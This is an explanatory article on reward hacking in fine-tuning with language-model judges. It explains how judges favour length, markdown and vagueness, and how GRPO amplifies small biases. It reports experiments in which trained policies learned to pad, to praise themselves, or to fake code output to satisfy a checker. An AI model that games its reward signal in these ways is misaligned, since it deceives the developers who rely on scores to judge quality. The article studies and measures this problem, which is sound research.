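# Reward hacking of language-model judges in fine-tuning: growing verbosity and hedging

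## How is a language model trained on another model's scores?

A large language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous amount of text. Its developers then fine-tune it, training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For many tasks, a second language model supplies the score. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but the answers do not improve. Answers may become longer or include more headings or caveats, because these features raise the score whether or not they help the reader.

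Researchers call the model being trained the policy. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the policy's answers.

### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, which differ because it picks words partly by chance. The judge scores the answers, and these scores are the only information about quality that the training algorithm receives. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal weights so that the tokens (words and pieces of words) in better-scored answers become more probable and those in worse-scored answers less so. The next step starts from the changed policy.

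Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. A summary, a short story or advice about a symptom can't be checked this way. The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, but people are slow and expensive. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a label cost about 8 cents from a person and a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2. The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of £0.41 for three crowdworkers' labels, about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most a quarter of a cent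 for a self-hosted model. Both 2026 studies priced simple classification, which takes less reading than comparing two long answers.

The judge's speed matters at least as much as its price, because every training step produces new answers to score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps in about 120 hours. Each step took about six minutes and produced a thousand or more answers to score.

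The best argument for replacing human preferences with a language model's is that human evaluators have found it can work. Lee and colleagues at Google trained one policy on a language model's preferences and another on human preferences, then asked human evaluators to rank the results. On summaries, the evaluators preferred the policy trained on the model's preferences to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human preferences 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared directly. Both wrote longer answers than the starting model, but they still beat it after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy showed a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

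### Four ways to supply the score

Lee and colleagues mainly used the judge before training, to label the better answer in each of many pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels, and the reward model, rather than the judge, then scored the policy's individual answers during training. The judge tended to favour an answer for its position in the pair, so they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in a similar way. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times in random order. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the 66,000 pairs. A reward model takes little compute to run, but it becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it was trained on the early policy's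 answers.

A judge can also score each answer directly during training. Lee and colleagues prompted their judge for a score from 1 to 10, and Liu and colleagues used 0 to 9. Instead of taking the most likely score, both teams averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a 50% probability each, the reward is 7.5. Fractional rewards separate answers that would tie if scored in whole numbers.

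The judge can also compare the policy's answers with one another in pairs, but this takes a lot of computation. Eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so Liu and colleagues relied mainly on direct scoring.

The newest arrangement gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace its appeal to the opacity of a single score, which leaves developers guessing why an answer did well. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight:

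$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. In the experiments, a language model wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3, and pitfall items 0.9. Pitfall items were phrased as faults that the answer avoids.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has five items:

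| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct paracetamol dose for the child's weight | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Names the signs that call for a doctor | 1.0 | met | met |
| Advises plenty of fluids | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Explains that fever is a normal response to infection | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 | met | met |
| Weight met / total weight | 3.9 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

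Answer B gets the same reward as Answer A, which is short and correct, even though B is longer and gets the dose wrong. The items on warning signs, fluids and the nature of fever are presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. An answer meets the dose item only if the dose is correct, and the aspirin item only if it leaves something out. The rubric has no penalty for an extra paragraph.

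Rubric rewards are calculated in different ways. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative weights for faults, and an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault. However, every weight in the paper's own data was positive. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, and this version did best in their tests.

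### From scores to an update

Most of the experiments above turn scores into updates by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. From the answer's score $r_i$ it subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

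$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Groups are usually larger than in the example. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per group, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

The fever question has two more answers, C and D. Answer C gives the right dose, does not mention aspirin and does nothing else, for a reward of 0.49. Answer D meets all five criteria and scores 1.00. The mean of the four rewards is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so D has an advantage of +1.41, C has −1.41, and A and B have zero. Training moves the policy towards D and away from C. Answer A is short and correct, but it is not reinforced because its reward is only average. The algorithm also gives every token of D the same advantage, including any padding.

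The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, the division makes advantages larger where scores vary little. If three answers score 0.80 and a fourth scores 0.82, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. That is larger than D's advantage, even though D beat its group's mean by a far wider margin. A judge that consistently gives slightly higher scores to answers with headings can therefore push the policy strongly toward headings on prompts where the answers are otherwise equal.

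Most descriptions of the method include a restraint, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy, usually the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy pays for moving away from the copy, so a change in its behaviour has to earn more reward than it costs. The penalty applies to distance of every kind, to better medical knowledge as much as to longer introductions.

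In practice the penalty is often weak. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift only from a recent version of the model. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero after finding that the penalty did not improve performance.

### What a judge's score contains

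Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

**judge score = true quality + bias + noise**

Noise is the part of the scoring error that varies by chance, as when a judge gives the same answer a 7 and then an 8. It averages out over many answers. Bias is the part that depends on features of the answer unrelated to its quality, and collecting more scores doesn't remove it. Human raters have biases too, so *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) oversimplifies when it assigns noise to human raters and bias to AI judges. Lee and colleagues, for example, corrected for length because longer answers might have swayed their human evaluators.

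A judge can also make one kind of mistake more often than another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on science rubrics with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models, not with human judgments. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of its verdicts and withheld credit that the panel gave in 4.4%. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes from such figures that rubric judges err mostly by giving credit they should withhold.

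Training maximises only the sum of the three parts. This sum is the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that the developers want. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition, in which true quality has to fall. The wider definition suits padding better, because padding may do no harm beyond taking up the reader's time. Neither definition covers a run in which quality and bias rise together, although the score then exaggerates the gain in quality.

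DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, a model it released. It limited them because its developers had found that more steps with such rewards may lead to reward hacking.

Reward hacking is hard to detect because nobody can directly measure the true quality of an open-ended answer. If a program could compute it, developers would train on that program's output instead of using a judge. Human ratings come closer, but raters disagree and have their own tastes. Researchers therefore often check the training judge against a reference judge, a stronger model not used in the training. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel of three such judges a stronger reference and "not ground truth", though it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

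Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias themselves so that they could measure it. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise, in an answer. But the ordinary score, which stands for quality, still comes from a language model, with whatever biases that model already had.

### Bias, exploitation and evaluation

A biased judge, a policy that exploits the bias and an evaluation that shares the bias are three separate problems, although accounts of reward hacking often describe them as one. Each can occur without the others and requires different evidence.

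A judge's bias exists before any training, and researchers can measure it by showing the judge two answers with the same content in different styles. A policy does not always learn to exploit that bias during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues paired four planted biases with two sets of tasks, and no hacking appeared in two of the eight pairings. One of those two gave a bonus for phrases of blessing in instruction-following tasks. They hypothesize that the policy wrote such phrases so rarely that training had little chance to reinforce them.

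An evaluation with the same bias as the training scores can fail to detect the damage. In the same experiments, a policy trained with a planted bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors the habits this policy learned.

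An experiment's design can create the same overlap. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubric rewards beat direct scoring by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also judged which of the physicians' criteria each answer met, so any leniency the policy had learned to exploit could also have raised its final score. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a judge's taste in prose hardly affects the score. The two figures come from different subjects and training data, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the 31% came from style.

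## Which features of style raise a judge's score when the content is unchanged?

To measure a judge's bias before training, researchers change one feature of an answer's style without changing its content, then ask the judge to choose between the two versions. For example, one version might give advice on a child's fever in two plain sentences, and the other might put the same sentences under a heading, with the dose in bold. An unbiased judge would call a tie or pick each version about half the time.

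### Changing one feature and nothing else

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model usually does the rewriting, and a model told to lengthen an answer may also change the tone, correct an error or add a fact, any of which could sway the judge. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrote every answer twice. GPT-4o first exaggerated one feature, for example by making the answer longer, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The judge compared the two rewritten versions, not the original, so any traces of GPT-4o's style appeared in both.

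Even this doesn't isolate a feature completely. In the paper's own example, lengthening the answer weakens the claim that exercise improves cardiovascular health to a claim that people "may experience" better cardiovascular function. It also adds a figure of 30 minutes' activity a day.

Simpler edits are less likely to change the content by accident. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed bold type, lists or emoji from answers that already contained them. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating sentences they already contain, which can't add information in any language. When an edit needs a language model, people can check the result. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students compared each of 250 reworded, wordier answers with its original to check whether the rewording had damaged it.

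Studies report the outcome on two scales. Some give the share of pairs in which the judge chose the altered version, so 50% is neutral. Others subtract the share of verdicts for one version from the share for the other, so zero is neutral. A judge that picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter in 30% scores 70% on the first scale and +0.40 on the second.

### Padding and truncation

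*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) included an early test of length. GPT-4 rephrased the numbered list in each of 23 answers and put the rephrased copy before the original, so each answer covered every item twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a broader test on five models from 2024 and 2025. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, aiming to add elaboration but no new facts. In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary, so that the longer version really was better.

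| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padding pairs | The same, with step-by-step reasoning | Share of truncation pairs in which it chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 1.00 |

Both tests are needed to tell whether a judge responds to completeness or only to length. A judge that favors longer answers would pass the truncation test, because the complete answer is also the longer one. If a judge favors shorter answers, it would appear to resist padding but fail the truncation test by choosing the answer with most of its content missing. A judge that responds to completeness picks the complete answer and ignores or marks down padding. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o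 fit that description, while Llama and the two Gemini models also give credit for padding.

However, length can't be the only factor in the Gemini models' choices. In both tests, the longer version averaged a little under three times the length of the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version every time when the extra words added real content, but preferred it by a much narrower margin when they were mostly filler.

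The differences between model families rest on few verdicts. Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means a difference of two. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original. No human readers checked whether the filler was worthless.

The judge's prompt also matters, and the same change to it can make a judge both more accurate overall and more favourable to length. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o moved from neutral to a clear preference for the longer answer, and Claude's preference for the shorter one disappeared. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people have compared, the same instruction raised Claude's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 65%.

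Reward models vary as much as prompted judges, and some err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer of about 184 words first with a correct answer of about 171 words, then with a wordy version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that responded only to correctness would choose the right answer equally often in both cases.

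An older reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths. It chose the correct answer far more often once that answer was wordy, so it was rewarding the words. Several newer reward models did the reverse: they became more likely to choose a short wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. (The reward models also marked down expressions of uncertainty, which is a separate preference.)

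The effect of length on prompted judges may be shrinking. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose judges include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reports effects about a tenth the size of those in studies from around 2023. But it used a single rubric for comparing pairs of answers and one fixed measure of length difference, and it warns against extending the result to other rubrics or tasks. The result may not apply to judges that score one answer at a time against a list of criteria, as in much current training.

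Judges may prefer longer answers because they usually contain more information. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a judge's preference into the desirability of an answer and its "information mass", the amount of information it holds. In their controlled experiments, length affected the verdict through information mass. This would be consistent with GPT-4's resistance to a repeated list in 2023 and the success of Soumik's expansions, which elaborated on the answer, although the two tests used different judges. A longer answer is still verbose if the reader has no use for the added information.

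### Headings, bullets and bold type

Formatting often has a larger effect than length. For each formatting feature, Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they had that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 75.75%, counting a tie as half a choice. The figures for emoji and web links were both above 85%.

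The reward models in the same study had less uniform preferences. One called FsfairX preferred the response with bold type in 95.5% of pairs but the one with emoji in only 15%. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several known biases, though not those involving formatting. The retrained version preferred lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%.

Soumik had judges compare plain prose with the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold), showing them each of 50 pairs in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than for or against padding. Claude resisted padding best but had one of the strongest preferences for markdown, so a judge that resists padding may still have other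 strong biases.

The preference for markdown varied with the subject of the question. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Gemini's preference fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, and GPT-4o preferred prose by 0.45. Headings and lists may make a worked calculation easier to follow, so part of the preference could be legitimate. Each of these results comes from only ten questions.

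### Jargon and breadth without detail

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They also collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature, to compare each model's choice with that of the human majority.

In the jargon comparison, GPT-4o rewrote an answer in specialist vocabulary and then rewrote that version in everyday words. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 20.9%. Jargon therefore had little effect on the reward models' choices even though readers disliked it, so a policy that drifted into technical language would lose little reward.

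To create each pair of answers for testing vagueness, GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to mention many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. It then wrote a version of roughly the same length that went deeper into the most relevant aspect. For a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, the broad version covered data, applications, challenges and future directions, while the specific one described particular methods. The human majority preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the broad one higher. Across all the pairs, the reward models scored the broad answer higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half.

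The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed most from people on vagueness and length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that broad statements avoid penalties because they are harder to prove false. If so, a policy trained on the judges' scores could also avoid penalties by being vague.

The vagueness result is weaker evidence than the others for two reasons. The questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors supplied the human votes. Trading detail for coverage also changes what an answer says, so this test, unlike a formatting test, doesn't hold the content fixed.

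### How much comes from the preference data?

A reward model might learn these preferences from the answers people chose in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train their four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred that answer 54.4% of the time.

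They then correlated each feature with the choices on the rewritten pairs. A correlation of +1 would mean that the version with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. The average was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. This is consistent with reward models exaggerating a pattern in their training data, but it does not show how much of the bias the data caused. Length fits this explanation poorly, because its correlation with the preferred answer in the training data was about the same as its correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version.

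Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of cause, because they changed the data and measured how the bias changed. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. A small imbalance in the data is therefore enough to create a strong preference, but it is not the only source, since some preference for bold type remained when the data contained no examples of it.

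### Are judges only copying people?

People also vote for longer answers, so one objection is that a judge that favors length is imitating them correctly. The best evidence for this objection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fitted a regression that separates each model's strength from the style of its answers. Length was by far the strongest stylistic predictor of a human vote, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type.

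The longer answers on the site may also have been the better ones, as LMSYS acknowledges, because a model that explains its reasoning writes more and makes fewer mistakes. The votes therefore can't show that people like padding. The rewritten pairs separate length from quality, because Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened an answer and tried to change nothing else. The human majority chose the longer version in only 33.7% of these pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%.

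The individual votes were much less decisive. The raters' agreement rate on length was 71.9%, which implies that all three agreed on only about one pair in six. Random disagreement would push the human figure towards 50%, so it can't explain a two-to-one lean. But it does make any judge appear to contradict the majority more often. Across the five features, the reward models went against the majority in 39.4% of pairs, while individual human votes did so about 22% of the time. The true gap is probably narrower, because each rater's vote helped to form the majority.

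AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers, also suggests that judges favor length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same length. This correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. If the judge's preference for length had matched that of human voters, removing it should have made the rankings agree less. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar bias in judges of spoken answers, with every model tested preferring the longer answer on pairs rated as ties.

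High overall agreement between judges and people doesn't rule out an effect of style. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But agreement was nearly 100% when one model was far better than the other and about 70% when the two were close. Style can most easily change a verdict when the answers are otherwise similar.

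The objection has more force for formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models both chose the more structured answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Soumik found a much weaker human preference. Two readers, one of them Soumik himself, chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%.

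Both human figures are uncertain. Soumik's two readers agreed with each other on barely half the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues print the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, though this may be only a printing error. The results of Zhang and colleagues, who compared preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets, fall between the two. People favoured bold type and lists, GPT-4 usually favoured them more strongly, and only GPT-4 favoured emoji and links.

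Human preference is also an imperfect standard for quality. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved the language models' evaluations, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

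## Why does training turn a small bias into a large change in style?

A judge that picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time has a mild preference for length. But a policy trained on its scores can end up writing long answers to nearly every prompt, because the training algorithm can magnify small differences in score and adding length works the same way on every prompt.

### A bonus of 0.05 for length

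Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt. Four are long and four are short, and the judge adds 0.05 for length, so the long answers score 0.65 and the short ones 0.60. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.025. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_{\text{long}} = \frac{0.65 - 0.625}{0.025} = +1 \qquad A_{\text{short}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.625}{0.025} = -1$$

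If the bonus were 0.5, the scores would be 1.10 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The advantages would again be +1 and −1. When nothing else separates the answers' scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so a slight preference pushes the policy as hard as a strong one.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved performance when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Without it, the long answers in the example would have an advantage of +0.025 with the small bonus and +0.25 with the large one. The push towards length would remain, but in proportion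 to the bonus.

Answers to a real prompt usually differ in substance too. Suppose that substance varies with a standard deviation of 0.20, independently of length. The total standard deviation is then

$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.025^2} \approx 0.202$$

and a long answer's average advantage from its length falls from 1 to 0.025 / 0.202, or about 0.12. A typical difference in substance now counts for eight times as much as the difference in length. The size of the bonus matters again as well, since a bonus of 0.5 would give an average advantage of 0.78.

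The judge's bias toward long answers is small, at 0.12, but it applies to every prompt. In a training step with 1,024 answers, an unbiased judge would by chance give long answers an average advantage or disadvantage of about 0.03. The biased judge's 0.12 is four times as large, and it recurs in the same direction at the next step.

Substance varies more, but the policy has a harder time exploiting that variation. The right dose of paracetamol improves an answer about a child's fever but not one about tax, whereas an extra paragraph raises the score of both. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that surface features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so optimisation shifts towards them. Their argument is part of a hypothesis about reward hacking in general, and they don't measure how difficult either is to produce.

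The push towards length can also grow during training. If the policy learns to answer a kind of question reliably, its answers become more alike in substance. Once the standard deviation of substance falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the average advantage from length rises from 0.12 to 0.45. A bonus for having a list has no further effect once every answer has one, but a judge that gives a little more credit for each added paragraph keeps rewarding length, because some answers in a group are always longer than others.

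The case in which all eight answers are equally good is extreme. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items, works out a similar extreme, in which recommending an item that one of 40 people named earns the same advantage as recommending an item that all 40 named. One model's training became unstable under this rule, but another, with an added control on length, trained normally. The paper treats this extreme as a worst case.

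### Random errors and repeatable ones

Within a single group, random errors can do more damage than bias. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise in a judge's scores can give a better-than-average answer a negative advantage. Over many groups, though, such errors average out. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions. The policy still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, another model's training collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions.

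A policy can learn to trigger reward errors that depend on some feature of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones on long sums with decimals. A program could check the answers, so they could track true accuracy without a judge or human raters. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. With a polite opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker. With a word associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write something that looked like code and then give an arbitrary number as the code's output.

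Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a feature is before training and whether the answers containing it are better or worse than average. When a common feature tends to appear in good answers, true quality rises and then stalls, and when it tends to appear in bad ones, training collapses. A rare feature can still spread if it tends to appear in good answers, because training reinforces the feature along with the quality. A rare feature of bad answers usually disappears.

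Padding resembles the polite word more than the programming word, since a policy can pad a correct answer without making it wrong. For the same reason, a run is more likely to stall than to collapse, and padding is hard to remove. When Egashira and colleagues used the faultless checker at every tenth step, accuracy mostly recovered in the runs that had stalled, but in most cases the policy kept producing the planted feature. The faultless checker did not penalize the feature, and the other checker still rewarded it.

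### The over-optimisation curve

The standard account of quality that first rises and then falls comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained policies on a small model's scores and measured the results with the gold model. The curve therefore compares a small reward model with a larger one, not with human readers.

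The gold score $R$ depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measure this distance as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, and for reinforcement learning they found

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score gains early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the gain wears off. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back at its starting value at a distance of 7.4. Meanwhile the proxy reward keeps climbing. For larger proxy reward models $\beta$ was smaller, so the decline was slower. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, though Gao and colleagues tried only those two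 sizes.

Noise alone can't easily produce the decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of quality.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. A footnote adds that they had seen this in other experiments, where policies produced very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

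Length can also mislead a reward model in less extreme cases. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

The KL penalty did not prevent any of this. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early: the policy moved less far, but at a given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL distance, so a change of style may incur only a small penalty.

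*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An LLM judge, GPT-4, measured quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Planting a bias in a judge

Gao and colleagues measured the decline but did not isolate the feature that caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues chose a feature and added 0.5 to the judge's score for responses that had it. In this test environment, called CHERRL, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B was both the ordinary judge and the second judge, which detected the feature.

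The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases or warm closings, self-praise, and a rigid three-part layout. The table shows the six runs in which hacking appeared. Onset is the step by which the bonus was a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among top-scoring answers.

| Tasks | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
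| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

On HealthBench, the score of the policy rewarded for self-praise fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after it, while a policy trained without any bonus reached 47.4. These scores, like the ordinary ones, come from a language model. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the ordinary scores by hand, using the same rubrics, and differed from the judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check shows that the judge applied the rubrics much as they did, but not which answers readers would prefer.

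Wang, Hao and colleagues call the time to onset "discoverability" and explain it by whether the feature accompanies good answers early in training. The odds ratio measures this. If 20 of 100 good answers contain the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, and if 10 of 100 poor answers contain it, the odds are 10 to 90. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and its onset took more than 450 steps.

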